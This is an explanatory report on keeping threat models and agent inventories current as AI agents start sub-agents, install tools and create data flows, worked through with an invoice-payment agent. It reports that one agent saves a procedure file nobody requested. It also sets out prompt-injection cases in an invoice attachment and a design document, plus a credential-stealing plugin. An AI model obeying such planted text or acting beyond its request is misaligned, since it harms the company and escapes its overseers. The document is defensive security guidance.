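# Keeping Threat Models and Asset Inventories Current When AI Agents Create New Agents, Tools and Data Flows

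## Asset inventories, data-flow diagrams and threat models

To protect a computer system, security teams usually keep an asset inventory and a threat model. The inventory records everything they must protect, with its owners and connections. The threat model is a structured account of what the system is, what can go wrong, what people are doing about it and whether that is enough. Both go out of date when the system changes and nobody records the change. AI agents, programs in which an AI model decides what to do next, make this more likely because they can start other agents, write or install tools and create new data flows after the security review has ended. Most methods for keeping inventories and threat models current extend practices that are older than agents.

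### What an inventory is for

*Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, describes an asset inventory as an "organized, regularly updated list" of systems, hardware and software. According to the document, an organisation without this list cannot know what to protect because it does not know what it has. Teams need the inventory most when a vendor announces a flaw in a component and they have to find every machine that runs it, or when a password leaks and they have to work out what it gives access to.

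The agencies wrote for operators of industrial plant such as waterworks and power stations, and their fourteen high-priority attributes reflect this. Manufacturer, model and physical address presuppose hardware that stays in one place. Role, criticality, user accounts and logging carry over better to software, including software that runs for only a few seconds.

NIST (2024), the US standards institute, defines assets more broadly in version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework, counting data, software, services and people as well as hardware and facilities, if the organisation needs them for its business. NIST also asks organisations to maintain a record of their authorised network communication and their internal and external data flows, so listing assets without recording how they connect is not enough.

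### Data-flow diagrams and trust boundaries

A data-flow diagram is the usual way to draw those connections. It shows a system's processes, data stores and outside parties, and the data moving between them. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues at Microsoft set out a notation for it in *Threat Modeling* (2006). A circle is a process (a program or computation), two parallel lines are a data store (such as a file or database), and a rectangle is an outside party (such as a person, a web service or another company's server). One-way arrows between them are the data flows. Security work adds a dotted line for the trust boundary.

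A trust boundary is a line across which data or requests pass between parties with different levels of trust or authority, such as an administrator and an ordinary user in Microsoft's example. Hernan and colleagues call it perhaps the most subjective of the data-flow diagram symbols, and they recommend assuming nothing about the far side. In their example, a system collects sales figures from salespeople's computers. Their first diagram showed the programs on those computers in some detail. The second reduced the whole sales side to plain rectangles, because an attacker can send data to the server with any program.

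They also give rules of thumb for catching a bad diagram. Data does not appear from nowhere or vanish, so every data store needs someone who writes to it and someone who reads from it. Data moving between a person and a disk has to pass through a process. Similar parts inside one trust boundary can share a single symbol. The first diagram of the sales system showed nobody reading from the database, because the customer had never mentioned readers. A designer might well have considered them out of scope, but a diagram used for security has to show who will read the sales figures.

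### Four questions and six kinds of threat

Adam Shostack, who co-wrote that article, later organised threat modelling around four questions. Their wording took from 2006 to 2014 to settle, and *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains it. The first question is "What are we working on?" A data-flow diagram is one way to answer it, though a whiteboard sketch may do. The second, "What can go wrong?", is worded plainly enough for people with no security training to join in. The third, "What are we going to do about it?", allows for accepting a risk or transferring it to someone else, as well as fixing the problem. The fourth, "Did we do a good job?", began as a mechanical check (is there a diagram, did anyone file the bugs) and grew to cover whether the team found the work worth doing.

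The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, which fifteen practitioners including Shostack signed, softens the last question to whether the job was "good enough". It also defines threat modelling as the analysis of *representations* of a system. If the running system has a connection that the diagram lacks, people analysing the diagram will miss the threats on that connection, however careful they are.

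Many teams use STRIDE for the second question, a checklist that Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) drew up for Microsoft's developers in *The threats to our products*. It is named after the initials of its six threat categories. The examples in the table below follow Kohnfelder and Garg's, and the middle column gives the property that Hernan and colleagues pair with each threat.

| Category | Property at stake | Example |
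|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone forges an email so that it seems to come from another person |
| Tampering | Integrity | An attacker alters data on its way across a network |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A user deletes sensitive files and no log shows who did it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An eavesdropper reads unencrypted network traffic |
| Denial of service | Availability | One process takes up all the processor's time |
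| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A user joins the administrators' group because the system never checks who may change it |

Hernan and colleagues apply the STRIDE checklist to each element of a data-flow diagram according to its type. Processes get all six categories; data flows and data stores get tampering, information disclosure and denial of service; and outside parties get spoofing and repudiation. A new tool, drawn as one process with an arrow in and an arrow out, therefore raises twelve questions, and this work piles up when new parts appear often. The categories are not a rigorous classification. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* notes that they overlap a lot, since someone who gains extra privileges can go on to tamper with data. It is probably best to use STRIDE as a memory aid and not to argue about which category a threat belongs in.

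### Agents, tools and the Model Context Protocol

An agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions towards a goal by calling tools. The model is usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text, so on its own it cannot open a mailbox or pay a bill. A tool is a function, script, service or API (an interface through which one program uses another) that the agent can call to do such things. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a cycle in which the model plans and selects a tool, the surrounding software executes the call, and the result is added to the text from which the model makes its next choice. The cycle repeats until the agent reaches the goal, uses up its budget or refuses to continue.

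An agent definition is the stored configuration from which people start agents. Each running copy is an agent instance, which may run for only a few seconds. Some agents can start a sub-agent to do part of their task. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies warn in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that operators cannot always see when agents do this.

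Developers once had to write a separate connection for every data source they wanted a model to use. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents a common replacement. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol through which a server offers tools and data to agents. The application that contains the model is the host, and an MCP client inside it connects to the server. The client requests a list of tools and receives each tool's name, description and expected inputs. The model picks a tool from those descriptions, and the client sends the call to the server.

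Two provisions in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the specification, are relevant to record-keeping. The page allows a server's list of tools to change over time, and it recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a tool call. The protocol is now widely used. Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month in July.

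### Releases that people can review

The traditional practice assumes that a system's structure changes through releases, which people make and can review first. Practitioners seldom needed to state this assumption. Kohnfelder and Garg told product teams to look for threats during the design phase. In Microsoft's later process, according to CODE Magazine, a design was not complete without a threat model. *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a university course text, still describes the method as a way to understand threats "at design time". The Threat Modeling Manifesto calls for smaller, more frequent rounds that follow design changes, which shortens the interval between rounds but still requires someone to be designing the change.

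Even Shostack's choice of words assumes that someone is working on the part that changes. He prefers "working on" to "building" because it directs attention to the part being changed, where the team has the energy to alter things, and spares people from reopening every old decision. This is sensible advice for a software team, but it helps less when a part changes and nobody is working on it.

Cloud services had already weakened the assumption and made an annual inventory inadequate well before agents arrived. A cloud platform can start another virtual machine (a simulated computer) or container (a program packaged with what it needs to run) when traffic rises, and delete it an hour later. An employee can rent a new database in minutes without asking anyone, and a supplier can change a service without the customer releasing new software. NIST's examples of good practice, which the vendor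 Cloudaware reprints in *ID.AM-02*, therefore include constantly monitoring containers and virtual machines for changes to the inventory.

Cloud teams could partly keep their diagrams and inventories current by reviewing templates instead of individual containers. Containers from the same template share one design, so a team can review the template, draw one circle for all the copies in the data-flow diagram, and count the copies automatically. The same method works for agent instances created from a reviewed agent definition, but not when an agent creates a part that has no reviewed template.

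Agents also choose where to send data as they run. In an ordinary program, a developer writes the conditions under which data goes from a mailbox to a payment system, and a colleague can read that code. In an agent, the model selects the route for each input, and the input may come from a stranger. Hernan and colleagues wrote in 2006 that threats often appear only when people join systems together, because joining them breaks assumptions behind the separate parts. An agent with a broad choice of tools can join systems in this way during routine work. The extent depends on what people allow the agent to do. If it has a fixed set of tools and cannot start other agents, its list of components is about as stable as any other program's.

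### The invoice agent

A company might use an agent of this restricted sort to handle suppliers' invoices. Suppliers email invoices to a shared mailbox, and each new message starts the invoice agent. The agent has three tools: one reads the mailbox, one looks up a supplier in the company's supplier register, and one drafts a payment. A draft moves no money. An employee in the finance department, the approver, compares every draft with the original invoice and releases or rejects it. The company runs the three tools on its own MCP server and rents the language model from an outside provider. The agent cannot start sub-agents.

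The inventory is longer than this short description might suggest:

- The data comprises the emails and attachments, the supplier register with its bank details, the payment drafts and the log.
- On the software side there are the agent definition (instructions, model version and tool list), the MCP server with its three tools, the mail server and the payment system.
- Each tool has a credential of its own. The mailbox credential and the lookup credential can only read. The drafting credential can read bank details and create drafts, but cannot release them.
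- The rented model and the bank are outside services.
- The people are the approver, a purchasing clerk who maintains the supplier register, and the finance manager, who owns the agent and reads its log.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun would also list the integrity of the agent's behaviour as an asset, meaning that the agent pursues the company's goals and not an attacker's. No network scan will find this asset, yet most of the threats below concern it.

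In words, the data-flow diagram looks like this.

| Flow | What moves | Trust boundary on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier → mail server → mailbox | Invoices | Outside world to company |
| Mailbox → mailbox tool → agent | Message text and attachments | Strangers' words to agent |
| Agent ↔ rented model | Instructions and invoice text out, next step back | Company to provider, and back |
| Agent ↔ lookup tool ↔ supplier register | Supplier's name out, supplier number and open orders back | Model's output to company's tools |
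| Agent → drafting tool → payment drafts | Supplier number and amount | Model's output to company's tools |
| Supplier register → drafting tool | Bank account | None |
| Payment drafts → payment system ↔ approver | Draft out, decision back | Authority to draft, authority to release |
| Payment system → bank | Released payments | Company to bank |
| Purchasing clerk → register software → supplier register | New suppliers, changed bank details | Clerk's authority to company records |
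| MCP server → log → log viewer → finance manager | Tool calls and their results | None |

The diagram includes the clerk because every data store needs a writer. A diagram that started with the agent would probably omit the clerk, even though anyone who can edit the register can redirect a payment without using the agent. Two of the boundaries are also easy to overlook. The first is between the company's mailbox and the text of the messages in it, which is controlled by whoever sent them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat such content as hostile from the moment it enters the model's context. The second is between the model and its tools. They treat the model as an untrusted code generator, so the tools have to check its requests before acting on them.

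One threat is spoofing. A criminal may send an invoice in a real supplier's name with a different bank account on it. The diagram already shows how the company guards against this, with the drafting tool taking the account from the supplier register and never from the email.

A second threat is elevation of privilege. A dishonest supplier hides a sentence in an attachment that tells the agent to create a draft for ten times the amount due. This is prompt injection, in which the model follows text that it should treat as data. The supplier has no permission to create drafts but the agent does, a pattern that ASD's ACSC and its partners describe as a confused deputy. Filtering the text helps but is not yet reliable, according to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, so the company puts a check in the drafting tool, outside the model, that rejects any amount above the open order.

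The third threat is repudiation. If a wrong payment goes out and the log shows only that the agent's account created the draft, nobody can establish which email led to the draft or what the approver saw. The MCP server therefore records the email's identifier with each tool call, and the payment system records the approver's decision under the same identifier. The agent has no write access to either record.

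A reviewer answers the fourth question by comparing the diagram with the server's actual tool list and the rights of the three credentials, then sending a forged invoice to see what happens. The approver is likely the weakest part of the design, because one person who has seen several hundred correct drafts may stop reading them closely. The reviewer records the facts the answers depend on: the server offers three tools, no agent credential can release a payment, the agent cannot start other agents, and one named person sees every draft.

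## How new agents, tools and data flows appear

The reviewer's record of the invoice agent can become outdated even if the company never releases new software. An employee might install a fourth tool, the agent software's vendor might enable sub-agents in an update, or someone in purchasing might build another agent that edits the supplier register. The table lists six common sources of change.

| Source of change | Who or what creates it | How long it lasts | What trace it leaves |
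|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent | A running agent | Seconds to hours | A transcript on the user's machine, or activity records at the supplier |
| Script or recipe that an agent keeps | A running agent | Until someone deletes it | A file, plus an entry in the version history if someone commits it |
| Plugin, skill or MCP server | An employee, an agent or a project's settings file | Usually until someone removes it | Configuration files and new processes |
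| Agent on a low-code platform | An employee, often with no programming skills | Until someone retires it | The platform's own records |
| AI feature in an existing product | The supplier | Until the supplier or customer turns it off | Release notes, version numbers and settings |
| Link through shared memory or files | Usually nobody on purpose | As long as the shared store exists | The stored content, and access logs if the company keeps them |

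### Sub-agents started at run time

Public documentation of how new agents, tools and data flows appear is most detailed for coding agents, which write and test software for programmers. Willison (2026) wrote that coding agents widely supported sub-agents by March.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a sub-agent definition is a text file with a name, a description and instructions. The model compares the current task with the descriptions and hands work to a sub-agent whose description fits. The sub-agent returns a summary when it finishes. By default, it can start further sub-agents, up to three layers below the main conversation. Up to twenty sub-agents can normally run at once, but a session can start any number in total.

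Starting a sub-agent often changes the data-flow diagram very little. The sub-agent inherits most of the tools and MCP connections of the conversation that started it, so a team can draw one extra circle for all sub-agents started from the same reviewed definition, with one arrow for the task it receives and another for the summary it returns. The summary arrow needs a trust boundary because a sub-agent may have read web pages or files that no person has checked, and text from them can reach the main agent in the summary. Claude Code flags some summaries that resemble instructions, but it does not remove the text.

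A sub-agent's definition can also name an MCP server that the main conversation does not have. Claude Code connects to that server when the sub-agent starts and disconnects when the sub-agent finishes. The diagram needs an extra process and extra flows that may exist for only two minutes. A nightly scan of open connections would probably miss them.

Claude Code keeps a transcript of each sub-agent on the user's machine and deletes it after 30 days by default, so an investigator who arrives six weeks later may find no transcript. Users can also define a sub-agent on the command line, in which case Claude Code never saves the definition to disk.

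Customers can examine even less when sub-agents run on a supplier's computers. *The Responses API Multi-Agent Beta* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a test version of OpenAI's interface for developers, in which the customer's program sends one request and the model can start a tree of sub-agents on OpenAI's infrastructure. ChatGPT Work, an agent for general office tasks, also runs its sub-agents in a hosted environment, according to OpenAI. The user can follow their activity in the chat, but security software on the user's laptop has no local process to detect.

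A single request can also create many agents. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes an experimental feature of Codex, the company's coding agent, that starts one sub-agent for each row of a spreadsheet. A spreadsheet listing 500 software components would produce 500 sub-agents.

### Scripts that an agent writes and keeps

An agent that has worked out how to do something can save the method for next time, and many agents store these methods as skills. Agent Skills, an open format, defines a skill as a folder that contains instructions and, optionally, scripts. The agent reads each skill's name and description at startup and loads the rest when a task matches the description. A script in the folder is a tool. The instructions are more like an addition to the agent definition, since they change what the agent does without giving it a new tool to call.

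Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* describes an agent writing its own skill. A programmer types a command that asks Claude Code to run a program and check that a change works. If the project has no recorded procedure for this, the agent finds one by trial and writes the successful steps to a file in the project, although the programmer asked only for the check. Later runs and other agents follow that file. If the file is at the top level of the project, it also replaces the version of the command that came with Claude Code.

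When an agent saves a procedure as a skill file, programmers don't have to repeat the trial and error behind it, but the threat model needs a new data store. The agent writes to the file, and every agent that works on the project may read from it. If the skill includes a script, the diagram also needs a new process, with arrows to whatever the script contacts. Claude Code watches its skill folders and picks up edited instructions within the same session, so an agent can use the procedure before anyone has looked at it.

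The quality of the trace depends on where the agent saves its work. A committed file has a date, an author and a history of edits, although the listed author may be the programmer whose account the agent used. An agent with its own computer may leave only the files. Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* describes people running OpenClaw, an agent program, on an always-on laptop or rented server. They could let it create directories, install software and maintain databases, all of which it could reuse in later conversations and through sub-agents. Over a few months, such a machine can accumulate many tools that appear in no project's version history.

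### Plugins, skills and MCP servers that someone installs

Employees have long installed unapproved software, but now an agent can do the installing, and one installation can add several kinds of component. According to Anthropic, adding one file to a skill folder turns it into a plugin, which can bundle agents, MCP servers and hooks (scripts that run automatically at set moments). A reviewer who had approved the folder as written instructions would then need to review it again.

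Some installations need no separate decision by the person who runs the agent. At the start of each cloud session, Claude Code installs the plugins declared in the project's settings file. One programmer can therefore change what colleagues' agents load by editing that file. Skills in a project's subfolder become available when the agent first reads or edits a file in that subfolder, so two sessions on the same project can have different skills because they opened different files.

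*Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) describes an attack that CrowdStrike, which sells security software, staged at its conference in September 2026. Claude Code installed a plugin from a public repository. The plugin registered an MCP server on the same machine, and the server stole credentials on every tool call. Nobody had manipulated the model. CrowdStrike chose the example to show its product stopping the theft, so it doesn't show how often such attacks happen. The attack is still plausible, and ASD's ACSC and its partners also warn about tools and agents that load new packages as they run.

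An MCP server on a laptop may have the user's access to files and the network, but on the diagram it is easy to mistake for a harmless local component. Until someone has established what the server does, a careful team would draw a trust boundary between it and the agent, and an arrow to every outside system the server can contact.

Suppliers have begun to add checks. According to Anthropic, Claude Code now loads an MCP server from a project's sub-agent definition only after the user has marked the folder as trusted. Versions before 2.1.238 loaded such servers without asking. But the user approves the whole folder rather than each server, so Claude Code may not ask again if a colleague later adds a server to it.

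### Agents that staff build on low-code platforms

A low-code platform lets people assemble software from menus and plain descriptions. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) presents a low-code platform for building agents. An employee describes a routine job, and ChatGPT defines the steps, connects the tools and tests the result. The agent runs in the cloud, on a schedule or in response to Slack messages, and keeps a memory between runs.

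At the software company Rippling, a sales consultant built an agent without help from engineers. It researches customer accounts, summarises sales calls and posts a briefing for every deal in the team's Slack room. It probably saves work, since the company estimates that these tasks used to take each salesperson five to six hours a week. It also creates a data flow from call recordings to Slack, which would be missing from a threat model of either system made before the agent existed. Everyone who can read the room can now read a summary of what a customer said on the phone.

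These agents tend to leave better records than a script on a laptop because the platform has to store an agent to run it. OpenAI gives administrators each agent's configuration, updates and runs through an API. As of April 2026, it had promised a page listing every agent in the organisation but had not yet released it. Microsoft's inventory for Copilot Studio, its own platform, includes unpublished drafts and shows who created each agent, where people can use it and how it checks their identity. Changes typically appear within 20 minutes.

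An administrator can still misread such a list as complete. itelio's *Power Platform inventory to include agents, apps, and workflows* reproduces a Microsoft notice showing that the inventory did not include several kinds of automated workflow, or agents from a simpler tool called Agent Builder, until December 2025. According to Microsoft's preview instructions, the list of custom agents is available only after an administrator turns on tenant-level analytics, meaning usage data for the whole organisation. Topedia's *Copilot Studio Lite Agents are now hosted in a Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Microsoft now automatically creates a separate hosting environment for the simpler agents, but older ones may remain in the default environment, where anyone who searches only the new one could miss them.

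### AI features that suppliers switch on

A vendor's update can change a system's data flows without any action by the customer. Claude Code can start a sub-agent called a fork, which receives the entire conversation so far, while other sub-agents receive a written task and some background files. According to Anthropic, the setting that lets the model start forks on its own became the default in terminal sessions with version 2.1.232 and more widely with version 2.1.302. A team that reviewed an earlier version might have labeled the arrow to the sub-agent in its data flow diagram as a short task description. After the update, that flow can contain the whole conversation, including any customer data in it.

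An earlier version of OpenAI's *Subagents* said that Codex started sub-agents only when the user explicitly asked. The newer documentation also allows a project's standing instructions or a skill to call for them, and ChatGPT on its Ultra setting can delegate work on its own initiative. A threat model that relied on an employee asking for each new agent would have become wrong without anyone at the customer editing a file.

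The same thing can happen in ordinary office software. Suppose the supplier of the invoice company's mail server adds an assistant that summarises incoming messages and sorts them into folders. The data-flow diagram still shows a mail server and a mailbox, but an AI model in the mail server now reads strangers' text and can act on it. If it puts an invoice in the wrong folder, the invoice agent never sees the message. The company's network traffic might look the same as before, so the company would have to learn of the change from the supplier's release notes or a settings page. Suppliers can also alter tools that the company already uses, so the company needs to compare those tools with the versions it approved.

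### Shared memory and files

Agents that never call each other can still influence each other through data that one writes and another reads. Claude Code can give a sub-agent a memory folder that outlasts the session. According to Anthropic, up to 200 lines of the main memory file go into the sub-agent's instructions each time it starts. The recommended setting keeps the folder with the project, so version control can share it with the team. A sub-agent might save a false "lesson" from a hostile web page on Monday, and a colleague's copy of the same sub-agent might receive it in its instructions on Thursday, even if the instance that read the page ran for only a minute.

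Links between agents can also form gradually through use. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent whose outputs other agents come to rely on over time. The organisation checked the agent's permissions only at the start. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took the actions.

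In the invoice agent's case, such a link could defeat the company's main defence against forged invoices. The agent's diagram has no trust boundary between the supplier register and the drafting tool, because a purchasing clerk maintains the register. If the clerk builds a low-code agent that reads suppliers' emails and updates their bank details, a criminal's email can change the account in the register. The drafting tool will then copy that account into the next payment, even though the two agents never exchange a message.

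Reviewers who examine each agent separately could easily miss the problem. On each agent's diagram, the register has a writer and a reader, so it passes the usual test for a data store. A reviewer has to compare the two diagrams and notice that they contain the same register. Access logs may help, but if both agents use an employee's account, the log shows only that employee.

### How much goes unrecorded

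The best-known survey, Cloud Security Alliance (2026), collected 418 online responses in January 2026 from IT and security professionals at organisations of various sizes. The Alliance is a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Token Security commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, while the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. Token sells software that discovers agents and controls their access, so it benefits if readers conclude that they have many undiscovered agents.

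In the survey, 68% reported high confidence that they could see their agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% said this had happened several times. If the first two percentages refer to all respondents, at least half gave both answers. The Alliance treats this as a contradiction, and in many cases it may be one, but a team with good visibility is also more likely to find an agent that someone forgot to register. The answers don't fully support the press release's headline that 82% of enterprises *have* unknown agents, because they concern agents that people had already found.

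Respondents found the agents in places that fit the sources of change described above, most often in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language-model platforms with their custom assistants and plugins (47%). Online business software with built-in automation and workflows created by developers were each named by 40%. Some of the agents may have outlived their purpose. Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that only 21% of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% were highly confident that they fully retired them.

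None of this measures the proportion of agents that go unregistered, since a respondent counts towards the 82% whether they found one forgotten script or a thousand agents.

CrowdStrike says that one customer, an unnamed Fortune 500 company, turned on agent discovery in August 2026 and found 18,000 agents on its endpoints (computers such as employees' laptops). The company had approved 300. Columbus reports that CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, opened a keynote with these figures to introduce Falcon Guardian, a product that finds agents and can block them.

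The customer's 300 approvals may have covered types of agent or projects while the software counted copies, so the figures probably do not show that one agent in sixty was approved. CrowdStrike (2026) describes approval in Falcon Guardian as a decision about *types* of agent. The 18,000 included Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Kiro, which are coding products that a large company might have on thousands of machines. If 6,000 programmers each had the same three products, those copies alone would total 18,000. CrowdStrike would not tell Columbus how many of the other 17,700 were shadow AI, meaning AI that employees use without approval.

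CrowdStrike's numbers are also hard to reconcile. The company puts the current ratio at roughly 90 agents per employee, citing outside research it did not identify. At that ratio, the customer with 18,000 agents would have 200 employees, far too few for a typical Fortune 500 company. The customer might be unusual, but more likely the two figures use different definitions of an agent. The endpoint count also leaves out agents that run entirely in a supplier's cloud, so the customer's total may well be higher than 18,000, even if the share that lacks approval is much lower than it looks.

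Other vendors' figures are even less direct. *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports research by the security company Reco, and *Shadow AI is already inside your company* (Adebayo, 2026) gives Reco's average for small companies as 414 unsanctioned AI tools per 1,000 employees. Reco counted AI products of all kinds, many of which may be ordinary chatbots that cannot take actions. *Unmanaged AI poses new 'shadow agent' crisis* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey by the software company Veeam, in which 70% of organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa admitted that automated AI workflows handled sensitive data without full oversight. An organisation could lack full oversight even if it had registered every agent.

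Researchers with no product to sell do not seem to have published a comparable count. Guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners, which is independent of the vendors, supports the view that agents can escape notice but does not measure how many do. Unregistered agents are probably common in large organisations, but their share of all agents is unknown.

A useful study would have to specify whether it counts agent definitions or agent instances. If 400 invoices arrive in a day, the invoice company has one definition and up to 400 instances, and a single registry entry may describe all of them correctly. A company that wants its own figure could count the definitions it finds on laptops, on low-code platforms and in suppliers' consoles, and check how many have a registry entry.

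## What to record about each agent, tool and connection

The simplest record of a company's agents is a spreadsheet with one row for each agent, tool or database. The invoice company could list the invoice agent, the clerk's agent and the supplier register this way, but no row would show that the clerk's agent writes to the register and the invoice agent drafts payments from it.

Programs that generate inventories automatically also often fail to record connections between items. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared three such programs on 100 open-source projects that contain agents. One listed 3,615 items and no connections. Another listed 971 items, including agents and tools, but did not record which agent used which tool. The researchers' own program found 2,295 items and 1,008 connections. The researchers chose which kinds of connection to count, so the comparison may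 favor their program. Even so, a team could not trace a threat through either of the other two lists.

### The inventory as a graph

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points, called nodes, connected by lines, called edges. In an agent inventory, the nodes are agent definitions, agent instances, models, tools, credentials, data stores and owners. Five kinds of edge contain most of the security information.

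| Edge | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Can call | Agent to tool, or agent to agent | Invoice agent → drafting tool |
| Can read | Credential to data store | Drafting credential → supplier register |
| Can write | Credential to data store | Drafting credential → payment drafts |
| Started by | Agent instance to a person, event or agent | This morning's instance → a new email |
| Acts for | Agent to a person, department or agent | Invoice agent → finance department |

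Simpler edges link each agent to its owner and model, each tool to its credential, and each instance to its definition. The read and write edges start at the credential because it limits what a tool can do. If a credential leaks, the team can follow its edges to everything it gives access to. The team can also look up who can write to any data store that the drafting tool reads. The results would include the clerk's agent, even though nobody thought to compare the two agents' diagrams.

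The "started by" and "acts for" edges often point to different nodes. A supplier's email starts an instance of the invoice agent, but the instance acts for the finance department. A graph that merged the two edges would wrongly show the supplier as the source of the agent's authority.

When agents pass tasks on, the "acts for" edges form a delegation chain from a person through each agent that passed on the task and authority. In an example from *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a user, Alice, delegates to a planner agent, which asks another agent to read a design document. The document contains a hidden instruction to push the company's code to production. The reading agent can't follow it because it only has permission to read documents, but the planner is allowed to delegate code changes to a coding agent. If the reading agent includes the instruction in its summary and the planner follows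 it, the coding agent's request will also trace back to Alice, so a check of the delegation chain alone would probably allow it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping two separate graphs, one for authority and one for where information came from and where it can go. The software that decides whether to allow a tool call should consult both. In the inventory, "acts for" edges show authority, while "can read" and "can write" edges show both authority and the paths information can take. A "can call" edge belongs in both graphs because a tool carries out the agent's request and returns text that the agent then reads.

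### Definitions, instances or both

The hardest choice is whether to record agent definitions, agent instances or both. At 400 invoices a day, the invoice agent's single definition would produce about 100,000 instances in a working year, most of which would finish within minutes.

A list of definitions is short enough for people to review, and every entry can have an owner. It is much less useful after an incident. If someone edits an agent's instructions at noon and a wrong payment goes out that afternoon, investigators need to know which version the instance was running. The list also misses anything an instance received only when it started, as well as agents that never had a stored definition, such as the sub-agents that Claude Code users define on the command line.

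Recording only instances would preserve this history, but nobody can review 100,000 nearly identical entries, and almost all of them would describe agents that no longer exist. At one kilobyte per instance, a year of invoices needs only about 100 megabytes of storage. Collecting the entries is harder because the agent software has to report every start and stop, and a supplier that runs sub-agents on its own computers may not share those reports.

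For most companies, it is probably best to put agent definitions in the inventory and instances in a log. Each log entry needs the exact version of the definition, the start and end times, what started the instance, whom it acted for and which tools it loaded. An instance should get its own inventory entry if it can do something its definition does not allow for, or if it leaves behind a script, credential or other lasting component.

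*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides its graph in a similar way. A static layer holds agents, models, prompts, tools, skills and long-term memory. A run-time layer holds what happens during a task, including the agent's goal, reasoning, decisions and actions. Edges between the layers record, for example, that a particular decision selected a particular tool. An investigator could use this to work out why an agent deleted a file, but it is far more detail than an inventory needs. The graph has no separate node types for owners or credentials, so a security team would have to add them.

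Commercial identity systems have started to make the same distinction. Microsoft Entra Agent ID creates agent identities from a template called a blueprint, according to Microsoft. The identities have no credentials of their own, and the blueprint obtains access tokens on their behalf. For short tasks, the software can create an identity at run time and delete it when the session ends. This limits the harm a stolen identity can do, but Microsoft warns that creating identities at run time adds an unpredictable delay. A company that deletes identities this way should first copy their details to a log.

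Some instances last much longer. Microsoft also describes giving each user or organisational unit a separate agent identity, such as one security-analysis agent for each cloud environment. These instances may share a definition but have different permissions, so each needs its own inventory entry.

### A record for the invoice agent

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes ten groups of fields for an agent's record: identity, model, instructions, tools, memory and data, running environment, autonomy, links to other agents, logs, and the origin of the record. The format depends on people declaring this information accurately. The record below adapts these fields to the invoice agent and adds a column for evidence. A hash is a short code computed from a file or text, and it changes if anyone alters the original.

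| Field | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and purpose | Invoice agent, definition version 4; drafts payments for suppliers' invoices | Stored definition |
| Owner | Finance manager | Manager's dated confirmation |
| Started by | New message in the invoice mailbox | Mailbox settings |
| Acts for | Finance department | Manager's dated confirmation |
| Model | Outside provider's model, version fixed | Agent settings and provider's usage records |
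| Instructions | Hash of the approved text | Hash of the text now in use |
| Tools | Mailbox reader, supplier lookup and payment drafting, all on the company's MCP server | Tool list returned by the server |
| Credentials | Mailbox and lookup: read only. Drafting: read bank details and create drafts, no right to release payments | Access rights in each system |
| Data and memory | Reads invoices (untrusted) and the supplier register (confidential); writes drafts; keeps no memory between runs | Access rights and tool code |
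| Other agents | Cannot start any; may receive data from any agent that can write to the register | Agent settings and a graph query |
| Limits and approval | Drafting tool rejects amounts above the open order; the approver decides on every draft | Test with a forged invoice |
| Logs | MCP server and payment system, linked by the email's identifier; the agent cannot write to either | Sample of recent entries |
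| Record | Date of the last check and who or what did it | Inventory's own change history |

Dutta and Moharir let people mark a field as "unknown" or "not applicable" instead of leaving it blank, so a team can search for unknown credentials before it connects an agent to a payment system. They filled in records for 13 open-source agents, with more than 75% of the fields complete on average for each type of agent. These were documented public projects, though, and an agent that an employee built last week might be harder to describe.

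Each tool and MCP server needs its own record, because several agents may use it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives an example record for a file management server, with the server's name, version, hash, signature, last audit date, and read and write permissions for specific folders. A customer of a remote server may have no file to hash, but can still save the tool names, descriptions and expected inputs that the server sends, to compare with later versions.

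### Working out effective permissions

An agent's effective permissions are everything it can do, including through its tools, credentials and other agents. A program can work them out from the graph. It starts with the agent's own permissions and adds those of its tools and credentials. It then looks for other agents that the first agent can call or that read something the first agent writes. It adds their permissions and repeats the search from each of them until it finds nothing new.

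Suppose the invoice company adds two agents:

- A reporting agent can read the supplier register, including bank details, and write spending reports to a shared folder.
- A notices agent can read the shared folder and email suppliers.

Neither agent looks dangerous by itself, because the reporting agent cannot send anything outside the company and the notices agent cannot open the register. The program starts with the reporting agent and lists "read register" and "write to folder". It finds that the notices agent reads the folder, so it adds "read folder" and "email suppliers". The combined list shows that bank details could leave the company. The company can break the path by giving the notices agent a different folder or by hiding bank details from the reporting agent.

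*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) similarly defines an agent's effective autonomy as its own actions plus those of the agents it can influence. It assumes that influence may run in both directions between agents that can communicate directly, since an agent that receives a task can send back a misleading answer. The result shows that exposure is possible, not that the notices agent will ever email a bank account number.

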